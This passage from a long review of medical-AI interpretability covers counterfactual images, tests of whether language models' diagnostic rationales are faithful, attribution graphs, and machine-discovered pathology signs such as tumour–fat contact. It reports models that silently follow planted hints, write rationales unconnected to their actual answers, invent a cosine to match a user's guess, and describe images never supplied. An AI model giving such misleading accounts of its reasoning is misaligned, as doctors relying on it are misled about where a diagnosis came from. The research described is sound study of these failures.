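A cue that the generator can't reproduce will never appear in a counterfactual image, even if the classifier depends on it. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that their generators rarely changed the size of a mole, because similar generators are poor at making large changes of shape. Lang and colleagues' method works best on standardised images and can work poorly on ordinary skin photographs, where background, distance and lighting vary.

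Some researchers restrict what the generator can change. In *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers*, it can only stretch or compress parts of a brain scan. This makes the changes easier to interpret and prevents the generator from adding new tissue, but a classifier that relied on the brightness of a lesion would need a different test.

Researchers can check whether the generator drops cues the classifier uses by having it redraw a set of images without intentional changes and running the classifier on the results. If the AUROC falls from 0.90 on the originals to 0.75 on the redrawn images, the generator has lost something the classifier relies on. Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training set, such as a small mark on every malignant image, then train a classifier on that set and see whether the counterfactuals reveal the mark. Neither test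 measures how much of the classifier's behaviour the visible attributes explain together, and Lang and colleagues do not report that figure.

### Familiar signs in an ambiguous change

Experts are trained to recognise signs, so they may see one in a change that has another cause. In one case, skin that looked pinker turned out to reflect a difference in colour balance. Blinding reduces this risk. DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists did not know which image the classifier considered malignant, so they could not choose a description to fit the answer. Lang and colleagues' panel was more exposed to suggestion, because the social scientists read the clinicians' notes before forming their own views. But the panel's discussion brought out explanations that a dermatologist or radiologist working alone would probably have missed, such as the referral of the sickest patients. A combined procedure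 could begin with independent, blinded descriptions, followed by a discussion of causes.

A description should also make correct predictions about new images. If "wider veins" is right, a second ophthalmologist who knows only that phrase should be able to tell which image in a new pair has the higher smoking score. Researchers can then test the description without the generator by measuring vein width in real photographs and checking whether the classifier's score rises with it.

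Sometimes there is no description to test. Lang and colleagues found attributes whose effect was plainly visible when the two versions alternated on a screen, but the experts could not clearly describe or explain the change. The panel probably saw few of these, because the experts who chose the 15 attributes for it had looked for clear and plausible ones.

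## Can a language model simply say what it relied on?

Lang and colleagues' experts could sometimes see a change but not describe it. By contrast, a diagnostic system built on a language model can always give reasons for its diagnosis of a case history or a chest X-ray, in the terms a doctor would use. If those reasons accurately described the computation, nobody would need probes, sparse autoencoders or altered images to find out what the model relied on.

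A language model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time. To choose each one, it runs all the text so far through its network and calculates a probability for each possible continuation. The diagnosis comes from a few of these calculations, and the written rationale comes from perhaps hundreds of others. Information can pass from one calculation to the next, but the rationale need not depend on whatever decided the diagnosis. Training rewards text that resembles what people write or that people rate highly, so it can reward a good imitation of a doctor's reasons whether or not the model used them.

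A doctor cannot tell whether a model relied on the signs in its rationale by checking that the patient has them. Suppose a model classifies a mole as a melanoma because of ink on the skin, but its rationale cites an atypical pigment network that is really there. A dermatologist who looks at the photograph will find the network and agree.

Many systems write their reasons before the answer, a practice known as chain of thought. The network then processes those reasons along with the original question, and the answer can depend on them. But the model can also answer directly from the question, so the reasons may make no difference.

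### Removing the evidence a model cites

Researchers test a rationale by changing something and checking whether the diagnosis and the rationale change together. If a model cites a patient's stiff neck, deleting the stiff neck from the case should at least sometimes change the diagnosis.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasons, and copied out the phrase in the question that supported each reason. When the researchers blanked out one phrase at a time and ran the question again, the answer changed for only about 10% of the reasons.

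They also conclude that removing reasons helped more often than it harmed, but their figures don't support this. They compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT started with only about eight wrong answers. Across all the questions, each model's accuracy fell slightly.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models with 150 MedQA questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and removing a concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini chose an answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Its answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect but not when they removed the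 facial abnormalities, so they counted the facial abnormalities as cited but unused.

A low score on this test doesn't prove that a rationale is unfaithful. Fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light together suggest meningitis, and the last two still suggest it if the question leaves out the fever. A model that used all three findings could therefore keep its answer when any one of them is removed, and would then score the same as a model that used none.

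A high score can also mislead, because some answers change with the wording alone. Bolla and colleagues also reworded each question without altering its medical content. In three of the six models, this changed the answer about as often as removing a cited concept did, or more often. In the newborn's case, one of three rewordings produced a different diagnosis. The researchers also count "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept that drove the answer, but the printed case never mentions it, so it is unclear what they removed.

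This instability may explain why removing a concept changed 21% of correct answers but 40% of incorrect ones. They infer that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that several findings tend to support a correct answer, while incorrect answers are often close calls that any edit can change. Their comparison between models is harder to dismiss. Pairs of models agreed on the answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited, so agreement between two models is little evidence that either has given its real reasons.

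### Reading the rationale as well as the answer

It helps to check whether a model's rationale changes when the question does. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail at a time in questions from four medical collections, such as "mild" to "severe", "reports fever" to "does not report fever", or a child to an old person. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

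The table gives the average results for 11 models whose written reasoning the researchers could examine. Two of the four figures can be calculated from the other two by subtraction.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Much of the 72.9% that Xu and colleagues emphasise may be harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still at least defensible in 98.5% of them, so a model had little reason to change it. The reasoning could also have taken account of a new detail without repeating it, although the figure was almost the same (74.3%) when another language model judged the reasoning by its meaning.

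The 16.6% is stronger evidence against the rationales. The models always chose their most probable next word, so only the edit can have changed these answers, yet the reasoning did not mention it. About 85% of all the changed answers came with reasoning that left out the detail that changed them. Two of the 11 models account for roughly half of these cases. All 11 are also fairly small, and the researchers did not save the reasoning of the larger commercial models they tested.

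### Planting a cue

Another test adds something that should not affect the answer and checks whether the rationale mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues appended to each question a hint that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT followed it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases. The other two models' explanations almost never did, although the automatic check may have missed subtle mentions.

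A model has some reason to repeat an answer that the user states outright, so the change is not very surprising. The failure to mention the hint is more serious, because a reader sees a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint. In a hospital, the hint could be a provisional diagnosis on the referral form. A doctor who took the model's agreement as a second opinion would be counting the same opinion twice.

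The test works only if the cue changes the models' answers. Afolabi and colleagues also showed the models three worked examples in which option B was always correct, but the models then wrongly chose B in only 1 or 2% of questions. The models' explanations didn't mention the position of the answers, which is unsurprising given how little it affected their choices.

Some related tests examine what a model relies on without asking it for a rationale. Afolabi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". Every model they tested became substantially less accurate, which suggests that the models had partly been recognising familiar pairs of question and answer.

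### Editing the reasoning itself

If a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, damaging the reasoning should make the answer less accurate. Xu and colleagues tested this by cutting reasoning short, deleting or reordering steps, and swapping key words, then letting the model continue. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. Nine of the models also did about as well without writing any reasoning. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than saying that the reasoning misdescribes what drives the answer.

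Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, found a much closer connection in two models that answer questions about medical images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. They changed one detail in a model's own reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", so that the reasoning implied a different answer. They either presented the edited text as outside evidence or put it where the model's own reasoning would appear. The table shows how often the answer changed to match the edit.

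| Edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Put in place of the model's reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| – whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| – left or right side | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing its medical content altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content. The low figures for left and right come from only 29 and 38 questions, but they matter because confusing the two can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

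The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues' cuts and deletions often left no clear alternative answer, and the models could still answer the question from general medical knowledge. Bhowal and colleagues' edits always pointed to a particular answer. LLaVA-Med's reasoning was also only about 11 words long and often came close to stating the answer. If the reasoning for "Is the heart enlarged?" is that the heart appears enlarged, the answer will follow it. We still don't know whether the model wrote "enlarged" because of the X-ray, which is what a clinician wants to know.

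### Findings in an image that isn't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, again with no image supplied. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal results and refusals combined, and melanoma and a severe type of heart attack were among the most common. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model could still describe a melanoma in it.

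Four models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without images, averaged over six standard tests. Guessing inflates these figures. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is 80% accurate with images would keep more than 60% of that accuracy by tossing a coin. In a more persuasive experiment, the same researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored both the leading models and radiologists. It also wrote explanations comparable to those of models that receive the X-ray. Fluent visual detail in an explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image.

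A model may not rely on an image even when it is given one. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports tests on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One system answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. Four others did use the X-rays, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the researchers substituted an X-ray for which the opposite answer was correct.

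A model may rely on accompanying text rather than the image. *ModaLens* (2026) describes a test in which MedGemma-27B received a chest X-ray, the radiologist's report and a question. When the researchers swapped the X-ray for another, usually from the same patient, the answer changed in 4.3% of trials, compared with 20.9% when the model had no report. Many answers should stay the same between two X-rays of one patient, and relying on the report isn't a mistake, since it often contains the answer. But if the model answered from the report, a rationale describing the X-ray would give a false impression of where the answer came from.

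There is also evidence that written reasoning does draw on images. *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced the test images with blank ones and scored five models' reasoning against checklists. Accuracy fell by roughly 25%, while reasoning scores fell by 30 to 51%. Scores fell most for the parts that described the image or connected it to the answer, and least for the parts that recalled medical facts. For these questions, the models evidently needed the image to write good reasons, although some answers were still correct without it.

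Removing the whole image can't show whether a model used a particular finding. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a more precise test with three comparison images. The first has only the lesion erased. The second has a matching edit that leaves the lesion in place, to check that the model isn't reacting to traces of editing. The third is an unedited image of the same patient without a lesion. A specialist must confirm that the lesion is gone, because automatic erasure can leave part of it or secondary signs from which a model could still infer it. The models often gave the same answer after the lesion was erased.

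### The pregnant patient

All these tests examine only what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it responded to a short medical case. The patient is a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom the doctor should ask about, and it chose visual disturbances.

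A doctor would recognise the reason. The case suggests pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure and can disturb vision. Neither the prompt nor the model's two-word answer mentions pre-eclampsia.

The researchers separated the model's internal numbers into sparse features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. They then estimated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word, and drew the main contributions as a diagram called an attribution graph. It had four stages:

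1. Features for the pregnancy, the pain, the headache, the blood pressure and the liver results became active.
2. Together they activated features for pre-eclampsia. The pregnancy contributed most, followed by the blood pressure.
3. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can also explain the pain and the liver results, became active at the same time.
4. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for its other signs, including visual problems and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers.

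An attribution graph is an estimate, so the researchers tested it by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features. The features for other signs of pre-eclampsia switched off, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. Because the new answer fits the other diagnosis in the graph, this is good evidence that the model had used the unstated diagnosis of pre-eclampsia.

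In this case the rationale was also right. After answering, the model wrote that the presentation strongly suggested pre-eclampsia. Without the graph, nobody could have told whether that diagnosis had guided the answer or was added afterwards to justify it.

In *Beyond Explainability*, an article for radiologists, Khosravi calls the result "causal understanding, not mere correlation". That is fair for this one answer, but Anthropic's own researchers call it a single, brief case study with textbook symptoms, and warn that it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without human experts. The graph also leaves out much of what was active in the model.

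Their other examples are less clear. In one, the model's rationale was more orderly than anything the researchers could find in its computation. The patient was a 45-year-old man who was tired and short of breath and had swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and gave a long rationale about heart attacks and urgency. The graph contained features for heart failure, which drew on the swollen ankles and the breathlessness. But the features for a blocked heart artery received only weak input from the man's symptoms, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had taken urgency into account.

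The same work includes a plainly false rationale from a non-medical task. The model had to work out a cosine it could not calculate, multiply it by 5 and compare the result with a user's suggested answer of 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine. Changing the user's suggestion changed the result to match. Something similar may have happened when Afolabi and colleagues' models followed wrong hints, but nobody has traced those answers.

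### Features in radiology and dementia models

Researchers have studied the features of some specialised medical language models, but not yet in a way that tests a model's rationale. Bouzid and colleagues examined MAIRA-2, which writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. Besides the image, the model can be given the reason for the examination and the patient's previous report, so a sentence in the new report may come from the image or from that text.

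One of their experiments shows how a written finding can come from neither. MAIRA-2 had reported a possible infection at the base of the left lung and no fluid around the lungs. When the researchers increased a feature for fluid without changing the X-ray, the new report described a small amount on the left and gave partial collapse of the lung as the more likely explanation for the original shadow. The altered report reads as naturally as the first. Most of their attempts to control the report in this way were less successful, and features common in the training data tended to respond better.

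In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, ModernBERT, to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The model outputs a category without giving reasons. Researchers usually explain such a model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed, but different scoring methods often disagree. Mamalakis and colleagues instead calculated the scores from sparse features and trained another network to combine six methods into one explanation.

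The stability score measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so lower scores mean greater stability. For people with Alzheimer's disease, the combined explanation scored 5.05 without sparse features and 1.62 with them. With one of the six methods used alone, sparse features made almost no difference (5.61 without and 5.63 with), so they don't make an explanation stable by themselves. A stable explanation can also be wrong. The improvement carried over to a second group of patients, from Latin America, but the model classified only 55% of them correctly.

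### Turning internal activity into text

An October 2025 study listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* also found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. If they can, some rationales may be partly genuine reports of those states. But any particular medical rationale may not be, and the hint experiments show that many are at best incomplete.

Researchers are also building separate tools to translate a model's internal activity into text. One way is to train a second language model to take the first model's internal numbers in place of words and describe what they represent. For the pregnant patient, a good translation of the activity just before the answer would mention pre-eclampsia. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, such a tool doesn't require someone to name thousands of features one by one.

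But a language model writes the translation too, and it can be plausible without being faithful. The internal numbers also encode the woman's pregnancy and blood pressure, so the second model could infer pre-eclampsia from these even if the first model had never represented it. Researchers therefore have to test the translation as they would a rationale, for example by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features and checking whether the word "pre-eclampsia" disappears from the translation.

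Bouzid, Mamalakis and their colleagues did not use such a tool on their medical models, and Anthropic did not use one on the pregnancy case. Afolabi and colleagues' hint experiment would be a good first test of the tool on diagnosis. Researchers would know that the hint had changed the answer, so they could check whether it appears in the translation when it is missing from the rationale.

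## What happens when a feature has no clinical name?

A tool that translates a model's internal activity into text normally uses existing words, but a model may rely on a pattern that medicine has never named. Researchers can treat such a pattern as a possible new sign by naming it, collecting examples and testing whether doctors can learn to recognise it. Pathologists have done this with a pattern from a colorectal cancer model.

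Researchers can make three claims about a pattern that has no clinical name. To call it a predictive feature, they must show that it is associated with a disease or an outcome in patients from other hospitals, and that it adds something to what doctors already measure. To call it a recognisable sign, they must show that people who score the same cases independently usually agree. To call it a disease mechanism, they must show by experiment that changing the suspected process changes the disease. Grey hair, for example, predicts death within ten years and is easy to recognise, but it isn't a mechanism, because dyeing it doesn't prolong life.

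### Tumour cells beside fat

After surgeons remove a colorectal cancer, doctors must decide whether the patient needs chemotherapy. In stage II, where the cancer has not reached the lymph nodes, only a small share of patients benefit. In stage III, where it has, most patients receive chemotherapy, but the drugs and treatment length vary.

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, built a model to predict from tissue slides which colorectal cancer patients would die of the disease. They developed it on 3,652 cases from the Medical University of Graz in Austria. One network finds the tumour. A second turns half-millimetre patches of the tumour and its edge into embeddings, averages them and calculates a risk score from the average. They trained the model to give higher scores to patients who died sooner, without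 pathologists labelling which parts of a slide were linked to survival.

In two other groups of patients from Graz, the scores predicted death from the cancer within five years with modest AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.69. They still separated patients within a stage. In the first group, 76% of stage III patients with low scores had not died of the cancer after five years, compared with 41% of those with high scores.

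The researchers then tried to predict the model's scores from variables that doctors already record, such as tumour depth, spread to lymph nodes, grade and the patient's age. These variables left most of the variation in the scores unexplained. The researchers next used a separate network, which measures how similar two images look, to sort the patches into 200 clusters. They predicted the scores from how much of each cluster a patient's slides contained. The table gives the share of the variation that each set of variables explained.

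| Used to predict the model's scores | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard clinical and pathology variables | 18% | 18% |
| Ten of the image clusters | 57% | 61% |
| All 200 image clusters | 73% | 80% |

Three pathologists reviewed and described the ten clusters, so the described features have a coverage of about 60%. The higher figures depend on 190 clusters that have no description. The clusters come from the similarity network and are not the survival model's own features, although its scores follow them closely. One of the ten consisted of out-of-focus regions, mostly with low-grade tumour, and was associated with low scores in the first group. A scanning fault may therefore have influenced the model.

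The cluster most strongly linked to high scores showed small groups of tumour cells, moderately or very unlike normal bowel cells, beside a large amount of fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named it the tumour adipose feature, after the medical term for fat tissue. Patches in this cluster had an average model score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 in the next-highest cluster. Patches in which pathologists had marked tumour inside blood or lymph vessels, a recognised danger sign, averaged 1.03. These scores are more direct evidence that the model uses the feature than the percentages in the table, because each score is for a single patch rather than a whole case. Something else the patches share could still have raised the scores, and editing the fat out of the images would help to test this.

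This one feature, measured by computer, predicted five-year survival nearly as well as the full model. Its AUROC was 0.66 in the first group and 0.68 in the second.

Tumour depth does not fully explain why the feature predicts survival. The feature could partly reflect depth, because a tumour that has grown through the muscle of the bowel wall reaches the fat outside it, which pathologists already record as category T3. But the amount of the feature still predicted survival among T3 patients alone.

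Wulczyn and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the feature. Five annotators sorted 200 patches, half of which belonged to the cluster. The two pathologists got 87.0% and 90.5% right, and the three people without that training got 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. Five people are too few for a firm comparison, but medical knowledge evidently gave no advantage. It may even have been a disadvantage, because a later review found that some patches in the cluster contained inflamed tissue or nerve cells that only resemble cancer. A pathologist who noticed this could reasonably have answered "no" and been marked wrong.

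### Teaching the sign to pathologists

Sorting small patches is easier than judging a whole cancer, which may fill many slides. L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, taught the feature to two pathologists in Monza, Italy, who had 8 and 12 years of experience with bowel disease. The procedure shows what it takes to turn a cluster of images into a sign:

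1. Examples: the pathologists studied and discussed patches from the original cluster, along with pictures at several magnifications that showed where in the tissue the feature occurs.
2. A scoring rule: they agreed to record the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.
3. Practice: they reviewed a set of old cases to bring their judgements into line.
4. An agreement test: each then scored 258 cancers alone, with an ordinary microscope and without knowing what had happened to the patients.

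They gave the same score on the four-level scale in 72% of cases. On the simpler question of whether the feature was widespread, they agreed in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues compare this with published kappas for signs that pathologists already use, which are 0.23 to 0.28 for tumour in blood or lymph vessels on standard slides and 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding, in which small groups of cells break away from the tumour's edge.

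The pathologists discussed the cases they had disagreed on and settled on a final score. The table compares patients who had the feature with the 138 who did not, adjusting for cancer stage. A hazard ratio of 2 means patients with the feature died at twice the rate of those without it. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Amount of the feature | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
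|---|---|---|---|
| One place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

Only widespread fat contact was associated with a higher death rate. The main analysis, specified in advance, grouped "several places" with "widespread". For this combined group, the hazard ratio was 1.55 (1.07–2.25) for death from any cause and 1.86 (0.95–3.62) for death from the cancer, though the second result could be due to chance. According to medical records, only 36 of the 123 deaths were from the cancer, so there was little data for that comparison.

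The study gives good evidence that pathologists can learn the sign and that it predicts survival in another country. But only two pathologists took part, they had trained together, and the survival figures come from their joint scores, so a pathologist working alone might do worse. L'Imperio and colleagues also do not report how the pathologists' scores compare with the computer's measurements of the same cancers, so we can't tell how closely the sign the pathologists learned matches the original cluster.

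### The same sign, found by eye

In the same year that Wulczyn and colleagues published their model, a group led from Augsburg, Germany, described a very similar sign they had found with a microscope. Martin, Grosser and colleagues (2021), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, named it after the stroma, the supporting tissue around a tumour. Stroma usually reacts to an advancing tumour with inflammation or scar-like tissue, but in a SARIFA it has not, so the tumour cells touch fat cells directly.

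A cancer is positive if, anywhere along its advancing edge, at least one tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells lies directly against fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue between them. Kappa was 0.87 and 0.77 in the first two groups of patients. Martin and colleagues attribute this agreement to the simple definition, which doesn't ask the pathologist to estimate an amount. Foersch, Harb and colleagues later reported a kappa of 0.917 on 150 cases in *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers* (2025).

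Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked how far the two signs coincide. They reviewed 175 patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published as examples of the tumour adipose feature, and 117 of them (67%) met the SARIFA definition. All 25 of the most typical examples met it, and none of the 125 patches without the feature did. SARIFA is therefore close to a stricter version of the machine-learned feature. In most of the examples that did not meet the definition, the tumour cells were near the fat, but a little stroma or inflammation lay between them. In others, only mucus from the tumour touched the fat.

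Reitsam and colleagues next tested whether closeness without contact matters. They looked at 138 cancers without a SARIFA, 45 of which still had the tumour adipose feature, and found no significant difference in survival between those 45 patients and the other 93. They infer that direct contact accounts for most of the risk. This is plausible, but the group was small and half of the patients in the wider collection were followed for about two years or less, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

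The two research groups have refined the sign differently. L'Imperio and colleagues found that the feature predicted death only when it was widespread, whereas a single point of contact with fat counts as a SARIFA. The findings are compatible if widespread closeness to fat nearly always includes some direct contact. Pathologists could test this by scoring the same patients for both how widespread the feature is and whether there is direct contact.

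*The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* (2024) reports that heat maps from a different survival model also highlighted fat cells close to tumour cells, so the feature is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one network or one hospital's slides. The finding also suggests that the feature, which is visible under a microscope, had no name mainly because pathologists had not paid attention to it. The prediction of race from X-rays too degraded for radiologists to recognise is therefore stronger evidence than this case for concepts that only machines have.

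### From prediction to mechanism

SARIFA now has much more evidence behind it than the tumour adipose feature does. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area*, pooled studies that had adjusted for other risk factors. The hazard ratio was 1.77 (1.55–2.01) for death from the cancer, across 5,932 patients, and 1.53 (1.39–1.68) for death from any cause, across 4,545. They also propose a plainer name, tumour–adipocyte contact, because "stroma areactive" describes what is missing rather than what the pathologist sees.

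All these studies used stored slides from past patients, and two of the review's four authors belong to the Augsburg group that introduced the sign. Doctors would also need to know whether the sign should change treatment. In a large Dutch study, chemotherapy appeared to help patients with direct fat contact more than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. As of 2024, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues knew of no tissue sign first discovered by deep learning that had entered routine practice.

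It is less clear why contact with fat should matter. The fat cells might feed the tumour, or a tumour that already suppresses the immune system might reach the fat more easily. Wulczyn and colleagues also suggested obesity, inflammatory bowel disease and the shape of the tumour's edge as explanations. Some evidence suggests that fat metabolism is involved. Reitsam and colleagues found that cancers with the tumour adipose feature had higher activity of *CD36* and *FABP4*, two genes whose proteins help cells take up or transport fatty acids. But the measurements came from whole pieces of tissue, and fat cells also make these proteins, so part of the difference may come from the amount of fat in the samples.

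An experiment would be more convincing. In laboratory models of ovarian cancer, blocking the protein that *FABP4* encodes reduced the amount of tumour. A similar result in colorectal cancer, with a larger effect on tumours that touch fat, would support the idea that fat cells help the cancer grow. Pathologists can use the sign to estimate a patient's risk without that result, but drug developers need to know which process to block.

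### Chess and new words

Researchers have also taught people a model's concepts in chess, where a concept may be a plan that unfolds over several moves and so is harder to point to in a picture than fat beside a tumour. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrate these concepts, and the grandmasters improved at solving such positions. The experiment shows that experts can learn from a model that is better than they are, at least on positions chosen to illustrate its concepts.

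Medicine lacks several things that help chess players learn from AlphaZero. A chess program can judge a student's move within seconds, but the outcome of a colorectal cancer may take five years to emerge and also depends on treatment. A slide also leaves out the patient's age, other diseases and how other hospitals prepare tissue, whereas a chess position contains nearly everything a player needs to know. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so a move that puzzles a grandmaster is probably worth studying. A survival model with an AUROC of 0.70 is often wrong, and a puzzling feature may be the result of a badly focused scan.

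Naming a feature is a separate problem. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues test their proposal for new words on a language model. They add a word to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. They define the word by examples, each of which places it in an ordinary request and gives one response that shows the concept and another that doesn't. Training makes the model favour the first kind of response when a request contains the word.

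The researchers can then ask the model what the word means. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt describes a word trained on very short, one-sentence answers. Asked for synonyms, the model gave "lack", which the team at first dismissed as a mistake. But when they asked the model for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, it replied with a few clipped words. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone. A different model from the same company also shortened its answer in response to "lack", though less drastically. Hewitt calls such a word a machine-only synonym because it works for models but seems odd to people.

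Doctors can also judge a description, such as "wider veins" for a retinal feature, by what happens when someone else uses it. Teaching a model new words is harder to apply to medicine. A survival model that reads slides has no vocabulary to extend, and a new word teaches the model something when the aim is to teach the doctor. A synonym like "lack" would be useless in a pathology report even if it controlled a model perfectly. Hewitt also notes that nobody yet knows when models can describe a learned word correctly.

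### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Some features cannot become visual signs because nobody can see them. When cells die, they release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Pleiades, a model from Prima Mente, reads the sequence of these pieces and their methyl groups, which are small chemical tags that help control genes. Prima Mente used it to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, investigated what the classifier relied on.

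The researchers first used probes, which accurately predicted a DNA fragment's methylation and length from Pleiades' embeddings but were less accurate for its position in the genome. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation but not to fragment length, so from probes alone the researchers might have concluded that the classifier relied on methylation.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder and used the gradient of the classifier's output to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Pleiades encodes both methylation and fragment length, but the classifier seems to use mainly length.

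The team tested this idea without the large model by building a simple classifier, a weighted sum of ordinary measurements. They calculated seven statistics of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidate measurements, far too many for a classifier based on 81 people. They ran a selection procedure on 100 random resamplings of the training data and kept the 11 measurements it selected at least 90 times. They built classifiers in the same way from two kinds of measurement used in earlier research, then tested every classifier on 25 people from a separate study.

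| Measurements in the simple classifier | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell that released the DNA | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the other measurements. The estimates suggest this, but 25 people are too few to establish it. The interval for length runs from slightly better than guessing to nearly perfect and overlaps widely with the interval for methylation.

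The larger risk is confounding. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may predict the diagnosis because it reflects the disease or because it is associated with something else that differs between the groups. For example, if a clinic stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, DNA from decaying blood cells could change the mixture of lengths. The team reduced such effects by ranking the regions within each person instead of using the raw lengths. Testing on a separate study also helps, unless its samples have the same flaw. A stronger test would be to collect and process blood from patients and volunteers together, without the laboratory staff knowing which samples came from patients.

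The final classifier did no better than guessing on data from people with Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51). This makes it less likely that the classifier detects brain disease in general, but it doesn't show that the classifier can tell Alzheimer's from Parkinson's, which a doctor would want to do when a patient is confused or unsteady.

DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, and a piece about 167 letters long corresponds to the DNA wound around one spool plus the stretch connecting it to the next. Many of the selected measurements counted pieces shorter than the length wound around a spool, so Goodfire suggests that the disease disturbs the way cells package their DNA. Nobody has yet tested this explanation in the laboratory. But fragment length can be useful without a trained observer, because a laboratory can measure it directly. The equivalent of an agreement test is to check whether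 two laboratories get the same result from one blood sample.

### Searching for hundreds of signs at once

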